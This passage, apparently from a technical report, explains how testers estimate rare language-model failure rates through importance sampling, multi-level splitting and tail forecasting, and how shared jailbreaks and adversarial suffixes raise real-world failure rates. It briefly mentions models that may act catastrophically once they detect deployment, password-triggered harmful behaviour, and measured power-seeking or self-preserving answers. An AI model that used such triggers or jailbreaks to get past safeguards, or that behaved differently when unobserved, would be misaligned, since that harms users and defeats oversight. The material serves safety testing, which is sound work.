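| Draws needed with naive sampling | about 2 million | about 10,000 |

When only region A fails, the tester's q is far better than naive sampling. When B fails too, q is about 900 times worse, because she samples less from B, where nearly all the failures are. She could calculate the 9 million only if she already knew about region B.

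Beh and colleagues prove the sharper condition that n must be much larger than the weight divided by F for nearly all failures that occur in use. For region B, that ratio is about 10 million. They also point out that if a sample contains c failing draws on average, the probability that it contains none is about e^−c, in which case the estimate is exactly zero. With c = 1, that happens 37 percent of the time.

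The tester can limit the error by taking some of her draws from D. If a tenth of them come from D, no weight can exceed 10, so a rare hit can't push the estimate to 1. But she can only find failures that her search missed through the draws from D, as in naive sampling. She would still need about 30,000 of those, and 300,000 draws in total, for a 95 percent chance of seeing region B at all.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a way to close this gap for ordinary neural networks by estimating how often two similar inputs lead to very different outputs. Their algorithm first uses a technique from program analysis to calculate a region that provably contains every such pair, but may also contain many harmless ones. It then uses importance sampling inside that region to estimate how much of it consists of real violations. Mangal and colleagues described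 the algorithm before they had finished building it, and proofs about networks require a great deal of computation as the networks grow.

### Splitting a rare event into levels

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) made one of the first estimates of this kind for neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They adapted multi-level splitting, which physicists had used since the 1950s, to networks that classify images and other numerical inputs. They avoided importance sampling because it works poorly when inputs have many dimensions.

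Multi-level splitting needs a score that rises as the network gets closer to an error and reaches zero when it makes one. The program draws 10,000 inputs from the input distribution and sets the first level so that a tenth of the scores lie above it. It discards the inputs below the level and copies the rest until it has 10,000 again. To make the copies differ, it moves each one through a long series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. The result approximates a fresh sample from the input distribution, restricted to inputs above the level. The program then sets a new level so that a tenth of this sample lies above it, and repeats until the level reaches zero.

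The probability of an error is the product of the fractions that survived. If the program passes six levels with a tenth surviving each time, and three tenths of the last sample are errors, the estimate is

0.1⁶ · 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁷

Like an adversarial search, the program moves towards failure by keeping the highest-scoring inputs. But it starts from a random sample of the input distribution, generates new inputs in a way that is consistent with that distribution, and records the share of inputs it discards at each level, whereas a greedy search discards them without counting.

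Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had written 500 properties that the network should satisfy, each covering a range of inputs. Formal verification, which proves whether any violation exists, had found violations of 172 properties and shown that the other 328 always hold. Splitting gave the same yes-or-no answer for all 500. Naive sampling with 10 billion inputs per property missed the violations of eight properties because they were too rare. Naive sampling also took about three minutes per property, while splitting took about three seconds.

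For the 172 violated properties, splitting also gave the probability of a violation, which formal verification does not provide. Webb and colleagues argue that this matters because almost any useful network can be made to err on some input, and a manufacturer has to decide whether it errs rarely enough. In another experiment, they tracked a digit classifier through training meant to protect it against small changes to the image. The probability of an error under changes three times as large started to rise again after about 20 rounds of training. The verification method they used for comparison ran out of memory for changes of that size.

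These probabilities are calculated over a distribution the researchers chose, in which every permitted input is equally likely. They also depend on the random steps mixing the inputs well enough. Webb and colleagues caution that the method may be unsuitable against a real adversary, who may care about the nearest error however rare it is. The program stops once its estimate falls below a set minimum, so it can report zero even when a very rare error exists.

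### Two methods for rare tokens

Wu and Hilton extended the problem to language models in the experiments described earlier, where a failure is a particular next token, called the target token. They used models with one, two and four layers. For each model and each of the eight prompt distributions, they chose up to 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they knew from running 2³² (about four billion) random prompts.

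Each estimation method was allowed roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls per target token. A tester who ran that many random prompts would have less than a 1 percent chance of seeing a token with a probability of 10⁻⁷ even once.

Both of Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods start from the target token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The logit's gradient shows roughly how much the logit would rise if a different token stood at a given position in the prompt. A search would use this estimate to pick the best replacement, but Wu and Hilton use it to sample better replacements more often.

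Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) gives each position in the prompt its own distribution. Let pᵢ(v) be the original probability of token v at position i, and sᵢ(v) its average gradient score there. The new probability is

qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T)

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the values so that they add up to one. T is a temperature, separate from the one the model uses to write its answers. At T = 1, a token with a score of 3 becomes about 20 times more likely relative to a token with a score of 0. A very high T barely changes the original distribution. As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring tokens, much as in a greedy search.

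The program starts with all scores at zero, so its first batch of 256 prompts comes from the original distribution. It computes the gradients on this batch, updates the scores and draws the next batch from the new distribution. It does this 256 times. Because the positions are independent, q(x) is the product of the prompt's token probabilities, and the program can calculate each prompt's weight exactly. The final estimate is the average over all batches, including the early ones that contain few or no failures.

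ITGIS can't represent dependencies between tokens. If the target token becomes likely only when the last two tokens of the prompt are identical, no choice of separate probabilities for the two positions can represent that condition.

### From a gradient attack to a random walk

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole prompts. Let M(x) be the target token's logit after prompt x. The proposal distribution is

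q(x) = p(x) · exp(M(x)/T) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can list all prompts to draw from this distribution directly. Instead, MHIS changes one prompt step by step, using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard recipe for a random walk that visits each state as often as a chosen distribution requires. Wu and Hilton adapted the steps from Zou and colleagues' suffix search:

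1. Pick a position in the prompt at random.
2. Compute the gradient there, which gives each possible replacement token v a score g(v).
3. Draw a replacement with a probability proportional to pᵢ(v) · exp(g(v)/T).
4. Move to the new prompt x′ with the probability below. Otherwise stay at x and count it again.

probability of moving = min(1, [q(x′) · φ(x|x′)] / [q(x) · φ(x′|x)])

Here φ(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x, and φ(x|x′) is the probability of proposing x from x′. The program can compute both from the gradients at the two prompts, and the unknown Z cancels. Unlike the original search, MHIS draws a single replacement at random, sometimes rejects an improvement, and sometimes accepts a worse prompt. It is therefore a slower attack, but in the long run it visits prompts in known proportions.

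MHIS runs 32 walks in parallel. It discards the first 1,024 steps of each, while the walk still depends on where it started, and keeps the next 2,048. It then estimates Z from the same prompts, which simplifies the final estimate to

estimate = (sum of exp(−M(x)/T) over failing prompts) / (sum of exp(−M(x)/T) over all prompts)

The denominator must include the harmless prompts. If the program kept only the failures, as an attack does, the two sums would be equal and every estimate would be 1.

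### How accurate the estimates were

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability and the estimate:

loss = true/estimate − ln(true/estimate) − 1

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The larger penalty for underestimates suits safety testing, but the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the methods often returned. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a fitted curve that raised the zeros to a small positive number.

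The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The first row is the loss from guessing the same well-chosen number for every token, which is about what naive sampling achieves with this budget.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both methods beat the constant guess at every model size and did better on average than Wu and Hilton's other approach, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations. ITGIS got worse as the models grew. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which MHIS can account for.

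Even the better results are rough. An estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high would have a loss of 1.48. Losses also differ widely between distributions, which the average does not show. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on prompts that spell out an acronym, but 2.30 on strings of capitalised programming terms, where the constant guess had a loss of 2.49.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test on the same models and distributions and judged importance sampling less favourably. They objected to the fitted curve because Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to fit it, and a tester who needs an estimate doesn't have those. Without the curve, ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they never found a prompt that produced them.

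Parulekar and Liu used a loss that stays finite at zero and treats overestimates and underestimates about equally. At all three model sizes, both methods had an average loss more than three times as high as that of estimates from internal activations. The size of this gap depends on the penalty for an estimate of zero, which the researchers have to choose. But zero is the least useful estimate for a tester, who can't tell from it whether the failure is impossible or the program just didn't find it.

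The "true" probabilities used to test the methods are also estimates from samples. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² (about four billion) prompts, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48 percent. This error is small compared with the errors of the methods, but even this many samples are barely enough to check an estimate at this level.

### When nobody can find a failure

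Importance sampling estimates a failure probability of zero unless at least one draw fails, so Wu and Hilton say it is at least as hard as searching for a failure. They illustrate this limit with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input.

If a failure is one particular 256-bit output, its probability under a broad distribution of inputs should be 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. But ITGIS, MHIS and every other method that has to find an input with that output would return zero. Multi-level splitting would also fail, because partial successes don't lead towards a full one.

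The estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ comes from knowing how the function works and assuming that it behaves like a random one. That assumption could be wrong for a particular output. Wu and Hilton use the example to argue for methods that estimate a probability from a model's internal workings without first finding a failure. A language model could similarly contain a harmful behaviour that only a secret password triggers. A search would be hopeless, but someone who could read the mechanism might be able to work out the password's length and how rarely anyone would type it by accident.

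### From random tokens to real prompts

Wu and Hilton's experiments are much simpler than a test of a real service. Each token in a prompt is drawn independently, so their "English" prompts are strings of common words in random order. The failure is a single output token, which a developer could easily block with a filter if it were dangerous. The model is sampled at temperature 0, so r(x) is always 0 or 1.

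The restriction to one output token is probably the easiest to remove. Wu and Hilton note that a failure can be any property a program can check, including another model's judgment of, for example, whether a piece of code contains bugs. The identity also allows for random responses. But the gradient methods need a score that changes smoothly with the prompt, and a yes-or-no verdict on a long answer doesn't provide one.

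Without the assumption of independent tokens, the tester needs p(x) for natural text, which is harder to obtain. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of this work, suggests using a generative model to define the input distribution. A language model that imitates users could generate prompts and also calculate any prompt's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The resulting estimate would be the failure rate on the imitation's prompts rather than real users' prompts. Small errors in the imitation also compound. If it overestimates the probability of each token in a failing 40-token prompt by 5 percent, it overestimates the probability of the whole prompt by a factor of 1.05⁴⁰, or about seven.

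Longer prompts also require more draws, because the exponent L in Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula is a sum over the prompt's tokens. Even if the tester's q is good enough that each token adds only 0.1 to L, she needs e⁴, or about 55, draws for 40-token prompts and e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, for 200-token prompts.

Two papers from 2026 go beyond Wu and Hilton's methods, but neither extends to realistic prompts. Parulekar and Liu applied multi-level splitting to internal activations, but kept Wu and Hilton's random input tokens and single output token, and left natural prompts to future work. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) call Wu and Hilton's setting limited and study whole passages of 100 tokens. They estimated how often a model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. But they kept the prompt fixed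 while estimating each distribution, and they say that work on commercial models will have to account for the variety of user prompts. Angell and colleagues also keep the prompt fixed when they use importance sampling on the responses to one request.

One part of Dorman and colleagues' method could still help with prompts. Their program cuts a passage off at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to its score. The passage's original probability cancels out of the weight, so the program never has to calculate it. If a tester had a model that imitated users, she could change prompts in the same way, and would only need to sample from that model, not know its token probabilities.

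Wu and Hilton also suggest using an input distribution broader than ordinary traffic to test whether a model that behaves well in training would do something catastrophic when it detects signs that it has been deployed. The distribution would give at least a tiny probability to any input that could arrive after release. Any estimate above zero would be alarming, even though it would not measure how often the behaviour would occur in use.

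The manager of the toxic-gas service needs the opposite, a distribution as close as possible to what his users send. His logs contain millions of their prompts, but counting them doesn't give him p(x) for a prompt that an attack program has just written. Most such prompts won't be in the logs, and he can't tell from a count of zero whether p(x) is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻⁵⁰.

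## Forecasting failures from randomly drawn queries

The manager doesn't have to calculate p(x) if the tester draws prompts at random from his logs, because each prompt then turns up about as often as users send it. Suppose she draws n prompts, estimates r(x) for each by repeated sampling, and notes the largest value. Her search also gave her a single worst prompt, but from this one she can infer something about how often such prompts occur, because she knows it was the worst of n random draws.

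### Random and optimised maxima

Define Q(n) so that one prompt in n from the input distribution D has an elicitation probability r(x) of at least Q(n). The largest r(x) among n random prompts is a rough estimate of Q(n). All n prompts fall below Q(n) with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37 percent, so the largest r(x) reaches Q(n) about 63 percent of the time.

The zero-failure bound also applies here. With 95 percent confidence, at most about 3/n of all prompts have a higher r(x) than the largest value in the sample. If the largest value among 1,000 prompts is M, the failure rate F is at most about M + 0.003, even if every prompt with r(x) above M always fails.

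We can't estimate how common failures are from the highest r(x) that an optimiser finds. If a search returns a prompt with an r(x) of 0.9 after 1,000 steps, one prompt in ten might be that bad, or one in 10³⁴. The number of steps depends on how well the search program increases r(x), so it can't replace n, the number of randomly drawn queries.

On the five-prompt service, the search returned the suffix prompt, which has an r(x) of 0.9. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, the largest r(x) would be 0.002 about 57 percent of the time, 0.00001 about 33 percent of the time, and 0.05 or more about 10 percent of the time. The tester would need about a million draws to have a good chance of drawing a prompt with an r(x) of 0.9.

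She could also average the r(x) values in her sample to estimate F. But two thirds of this service's failures come from the homework and suffix versions of the request, which together make up one request in 10,000. Nine out of ten samples of 1,000 requests contain neither version. To account for such prompts, she has to extrapolate beyond her sample.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues developed a way to do this. They assume that the test queries and the n future queries come from the same distribution, and forecast three quantities:

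worst-query risk = the largest r(x) among the n queries

behaviour frequency = the share of queries in D with r(x) > τ

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − r(x₁)) · (1 − r(x₂)) · … · (1 − r(xₙ))

The threshold τ is a value such as 0.5, so the behaviour frequency counts queries that routinely produce the failure. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when each query gets one response.

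The aggregate risk is the most closely tied to F of the three. Its average over random sets of n queries is 1 − (1 − F)^n. For the invented service, with 8.8 failures per million requests, the aggregate risk for 100,000 requests is about 59 percent. The behaviour frequency can be zero even when F is not. For example, if a model fails on every query with a probability of one in a million, its behaviour frequency at τ = 0.5 is zero.

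### Extending a line from ten queries

To forecast Q(n) for an n larger than the test set, Jones and colleagues convert each r(x) into a score:

ψ = −log(−log r(x))

A higher r(x) gives a higher score. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that for high scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends the line to rarer queries. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an r(x) of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. A line through these two points gives the following forecast.

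| Queries n | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.002 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 0.017 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹·¹⁹, or 0.065 | forecast |

Because the scores follow a straight line, −log Q(n) follows a power law in n, and each tenfold increase in n divides −log Q(n) by 1.5. The tester can therefore forecast queries that fail several times in a hundred, even if no query seen so far fails more than once in ten thousand.

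The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three standard forms. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that produces the straight line. Jones and colleagues give only an informal argument that language models should follow this form rather than the other two, so the case for the method rests mainly on their experiments.

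### Accuracy on queries that a model wrote

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues asked about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusal training wrote 100,000 queries for each topic, all from the same instructions. For most tests, r(x) was the probability that the tested model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, or a keyword from that sentence. Either probability can be computed in a single run of the model.

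They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also tried what they call the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test set instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
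|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line was better on all three, but an error of 1.7 still means being off by a factor of about 50. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 86 percent of the time. With 1,000 test queries, the average error at 90,000 was 1.2, so the forecasts outside that range must have been far outside it. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34 percent of the time, against 72 percent for the log-normal method. An underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

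In a smaller experiment that came closer to measuring real failures, Jones and colleagues sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. The average error of the worst-query forecasts was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. If they had assumed that the worst future query would be as bad as the worst test query, the error would have been 0.47, or a factor of three. This experiment went up to only 10,000 queries, and a response can contain a keyword without being useful to an attacker.

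The researchers also tested behaviour without an attacker. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then measured how likely the model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question under each prompt. On individual questions, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method.

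In all these experiments, D is whatever the query-writing model produces from its instructions. A forecast for 90,000 queries therefore describes 90,000 more queries from the same model with the same instructions. Human users would phrase their requests differently, and so would another model. Jones and colleagues say they don't study shifts between test and deployment queries, and they note that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. They suggest building test sets from past usage or small beta tests.

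*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* presents a method that turns random numbers into strings of tokens from a second model's vocabulary, then uses a form of multi-level splitting to estimate how often such strings cause extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of second model, so the paper treats them as reference values for comparing models and warns against reading them as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

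### A test on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on human-written prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They defined r(x) as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest r(x) was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

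They trace the errors to three causes. The line is fitted to only ten points, so it varies from sample to sample, and on average its forecasts are too high. The true tail may also be curved, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Finally, the test set may lack a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment, which makes the forecast too low.

The last cause is clearest in their experiment where a model had to keep a password secret. Most prompts came from a few families of jailbreak templates, but 0.32 percent had suffixes from Zou and colleagues' search. A test set of 44 prompts has no suffix prompts about 87 percent of the time, while a deployment set of 891 has at least one about 94 percent of the time. When both happen, the line describes how the templates behave, but the worst case in deployment comes from a suffix.

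This may also explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were usually too high. Their queries for each topic all came from one set of instructions, so there were probably fewer distinct kinds of query than in WildChat. A service's real traffic is more like WildChat in this respect, so forecasts from the manager's logs are likely to be too low more often than Jones and colleagues' were.

Even a recent sample of traffic may not be close enough to next month's traffic to forecast its worst query. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be nearly identical by standard measures but have very different values of Q(n) when n is large. Suppose a new kind of prompt with a high r(x) starts to make up two in every billion requests. This hardly changes the distribution, but Q(1,000,000,000) jumps to the level of the new prompts. If the new prompts fail half the time, F rises by only one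 in a billion. Forecasts of the worst query are therefore much more sensitive to such shifts than estimates of F are.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its highest scores follow the line extrapolated from a small test set. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and greatly lowered the worst leak probability. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The training needs a large set of prompts that resemble those in deployment, so it still requires knowing what users send.

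Williams and colleagues avoid both the generator and the extrapolation by replaying real ChatGPT conversations, but this misses very rare failures. To catch those, they suggest oversampling conversations likely to go wrong and correcting for the bias afterwards, which is importance sampling with real traffic as D.

### Forecasting compared with optimisation

Jones and colleagues discuss adversarial search as another way to find rare behaviours, and describe two kinds of error it can make. A search gives a false positive when it finds a behaviour too rare to come up in practice, and a false negative when it looks in the wrong part of the input space or gets stuck before reaching the worst prompt. In one run, the suffix search on model B found a suffix that users almost never send (a false positive) and missed the common failures on cleaning questions (a false negative).

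A forecast from random queries can go wrong in other ways, because it assumes that the tail stays straight and that future queries resemble the test queries. With a sample of real traffic, the tester would easily see Model B's cleaning failures, because they occur once in a thousand requests. She would almost certainly miss a password that unlocks harmful behaviour, and she could not detect it from the line. Jones and colleagues think developers can make better decisions by weighing the assumptions of both approaches against each other.

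The forecast can also make a search more efficient. Jones and colleagues used it to choose between many attack queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and fewer from the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It identified the better option 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79 percent of the time. These forecasts predict how well a search will do, with D as the output of the attacking model, so they don't estimate failure rates for ordinary users.

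### Measuring r(x) when harmful responses are rare

Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of a fixed sentence because estimating a small r(x) by sampling takes many samples. But a model can word the same dangerous information in many ways, so the probability of one sentence may be far below r(x). Angell and colleagues address this by estimating the probability that a judge labels a response harmful, whatever its wording.

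This takes many samples. In their results for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6 percent of the requests drew a harmful answer when each got one fixed response, and 74.0 percent drew at least one when each was sampled 10,000 times. Neither figure is a failure rate, even for this list. The first leaves out the other responses the model might give when it samples. The second is compatible with an average r(x) anywhere from 0.0074 percent, if each of those requests drew exactly one harmful response, to 74 percent, if every response to them was harmful.

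The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With one fixed response per request, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of requests. With a few samples per request, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples. After 10,000, Llama had given harmful answers to 74.0 percent of requests and Qwen to 63.9 percent.

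To reduce the number of samples, Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to responses. They alter the model's internal activations to make a less safe version that refuses less often, sample responses from it, and weight each harmful one by

P(response | original model) / P(response | less safe model)

Long responses make these weights vary wildly, because each weight is a product over all the tokens. One way to limit this is to let the less safe model write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest. The original model's tokens have the same probability in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. This works well if the first few words largely determine whether the model refuses.

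This method matched the estimates from naive sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough to estimate an r(x) of around one in 10,000. The naive estimates used 10,000 samples per request, which contain only one harmful response on average when r(x) is that low. Much smaller estimates are too small to check this way in practice. For the request with an estimated r(x) of 5 in a trillion on Phi-4, a tester would need about 200 billion naive samples to expect one harmful response. If the original model has ways of giving a harmful answer that the less safe version almost never uses, the estimate is too low, just as the tester's estimate was when her search missed region B.

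The large effects of rewording are better supported, because Angell and colleagues checked them by naive sampling. For 100 requests, they sampled 100 responses to the original wording and to the worst of the 25 rewordings.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The rewordings were not meant as attacks, so ordinary users might well type them. But each is the worst of 25, so the right-hand column doesn't show how often a typical rewording works.

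Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the risk on new queries. They split 7,725 rewordings at random, estimated r(x) for 30 percent of them, and calculated the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds a threshold τ:

1 − (share of test queries with r(x) ≤ τ)^n

The predictions were close to the results on the other 70 percent. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both parts. The formula gives a probability of zero for any τ above the highest r(x) in the test set, so it can't replace the straight-line fit for rarer queries. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates of r(x) as the input to Jones and colleagues' forecast, and Parulekar and Liu suggest the same for their own estimates.

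### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also start from a less safe version of a model, but they extrapolate instead of reweighting. They blend the token scores of the two versions in a proportion α, where α = 0 is the less safe model and α = 1 is the original. They sample responses to a harmful prompt from several blends and measure how often each blend complies. Where this rate is below 50 percent, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as α rises, so they extend the line to α = 1. For example, if the model complied 10 percent of the time at α = 0.6 and 1 percent at α = 0.7, the estimate for the original model would be one in 100,000.

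They tested this on Qwen 3 4B with 200 prompts from HarmBench. Among the prompts that drew no harmful response in 100 attempts, they tried to predict which would draw at least one in 100,000. The method did as well as naive sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses. This shows that it can rank riskier prompts above safer ones, but a method can rank prompts correctly and still get every rate wrong by a factor of ten. It also beat importance sampling, but that baseline sampled directly from the less safe model, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues used to control the weights.

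Pernice and Aranguri note that their method needs another model in which the behaviour is more common, and that the straight line they observed may not hold elsewhere. Their method and Angell and colleagues' also require the tester to modify the model or read its token probabilities, which a chat window does not allow. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift the budget towards partial responses that seem more likely to end in a failure.

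Pernice and Aranguri suggest that their method could also estimate how likely a whole red-teaming program is to find a failure. The tester would run the program against each blend, record how often it succeeds, and extend the line to the original model. This would give her an estimate even if the program has never succeeded against that model. To estimate F, she would still have to apply the method to prompts from the manager's logs. Angell and colleagues likewise tested only fixed sets of prompts, and propose building a model of ordinary users to supply the prompts instead.

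## When attackers are part of the traffic

Attackers break the assumption that future queries resemble the test queries, because they choose what to send and change it when it doesn't work. Even if only one request in a million contains the suffix that the tester found, someone who wants the toxic-gas instructions can put it in every request once he has it.

### Rare prompts can become common

At that frequency, the suffix prompt causes only 0.9 of the five-prompt service's 8.8 failures per million. Suppose someone posts it on a forum, and a day later it makes up one request in a thousand, in place of some of the cookery questions. It now causes 900 failures per million, and F rises to about 908. The failure rate has grown about a hundredfold, although the model is the same. Ignoring the tester's prompt because hardly anyone sent it would have been right only until it was posted.

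People do share such prompts. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected prompts from websites and chat servers and found 803 accounts that had posted jailbreaks. Most had posted only once, but 28 had continued posting them for more than 100 days. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) report in *WildChat* that many of the jailbreaks in their collection of ChatGPT conversations were exact copies of prompts circulating online.

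Copying matters because finding an attack can be far harder than using it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the filters that Anthropic uses to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers looked for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Against an older filter they found 13 in about 695,000 queries, or one per 53,000. Against a newer design they found 2 in 226,000, or one per 113,000. With so few finds, the newer filter may not be better. If both were equally weak, the newer one would still do at least this well about a quarter of the time. But someone who copies one of these jailbreaks from a forum may succeed on the first query.

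The input distribution can also shift without any attacker, because real conversations may contain cues that test conversations lack. Suppose testers estimate the failure rate at one in ten million, but after release one conversation in ten contains a cue that makes the model fail one time in a thousand. The real rate is then about one in ten thousand, a thousand times higher. More random tests without the cue would not reveal this, but a search that found the cue would. This is why Wu and Hilton suggested testing on a distribution broader than ordinary traffic.

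This is a good reason to take attack results seriously even when the prompts look unnatural, but it doesn't make them failure rates. The suffix prompt's r(x) was still 0.9 after the forum post, even though F had risen a hundredfold. Similarly, a search that finds a cue for bad behaviour shows what the model does when the cue is present, but not how many conversations contain it.

### Splitting the failure rate

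To bring attackers into the failure rate, the manager can divide requests into attack attempts and everything else:

F = a · s + (1 − a) · f

Here a is the share of requests that are attack attempts, s is the share of those attempts that succeed, and f is the failure rate on all other requests. The formula is exact because it only groups the terms of the sum for F. Because s is an average over the attacks people actually send, weighted by how often they send each one, a benchmark's success rate can replace it only if the benchmark resembles those attacks.

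Suppose a service receives 100 million requests, of which one in 10,000 is an attack attempt. Attempts succeed 2 percent of the time, and one in ten million other requests fails. The 10,000 attempts cause 200 failures and the rest of the traffic causes about 10. F is about 210 failures in 100 million requests, or 2.1 per million.

A tester who measures the same attack on a list of harmful requests, with 200 tries for each, would report a very different number. If every request on the list has a 2 percent chance per try, her ASR is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 98 percent. Both numbers are correct. She could also get the same 98 percent on services with very different failure rates:

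| Share of attack attempts, a | Failures from attacks | Failures from other requests | F per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 10 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 20.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 20,000 | 10 | 200 |

Attacks and ordinary requests cause the same number of failures when about one request in 200,000 is an attack. Above that share, the operator gains more from making attacks harder than from reducing failures on ordinary requests. At one in 10,000, halving s removes 100 failures and halving f removes 5. At one in a million, halving s removes 1 and halving f removes 5.

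F counts failing responses, not successful attackers. If 10,000 people make one attempt each, about 200 succeed. If 50 people make 200 attempts each, there are still about 200 failures on average, but only about 49 people succeed. When a single answer is enough to cause harm, the number of successful attackers matters more than the number of failures. To calculate it, the manager also needs to know how many attackers there are and how many attempts each one makes.

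Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, split up the risk differently. They study classifiers such as the filters that keep banned images off a website, and define the probability of damage as

P(damage) = P(attack succeeds) · P(nobody detects it, given that it succeeds)

They estimate the first factor by running attacks on images an adversary would want to get through, because random changes would underestimate an efficient adversary. This is a sound way to measure s, and the second factor is useful too. If a monitor on the invented service catches nine in ten successful attacks in time, only 20 of the 200 do damage. But the formula gives only the probability of damage per attack, so an operator who wants the expected damage per year has to multiply it by the number of attacks per year.

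### From one try to a thousand

The 98 percent in the example is calculated as if every harmful request had the same chance of success per try. In practice, this chance varies widely between requests, which changes how the ASR grows with the number of tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model this variation in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* to predict the ASR for many tries from a test with only a few.

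They assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), which is the one-shot ASR. A small α means that many requests have a success probability close to zero. Averaging the chance of at least one success over this distribution gives a scaling law for large N:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

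Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation, which makes the factor in brackets 1.69. Each tenfold increase in N then multiplies the share of requests that are still unbroken by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4. The table compares this with a list on which every request has the same average chance.

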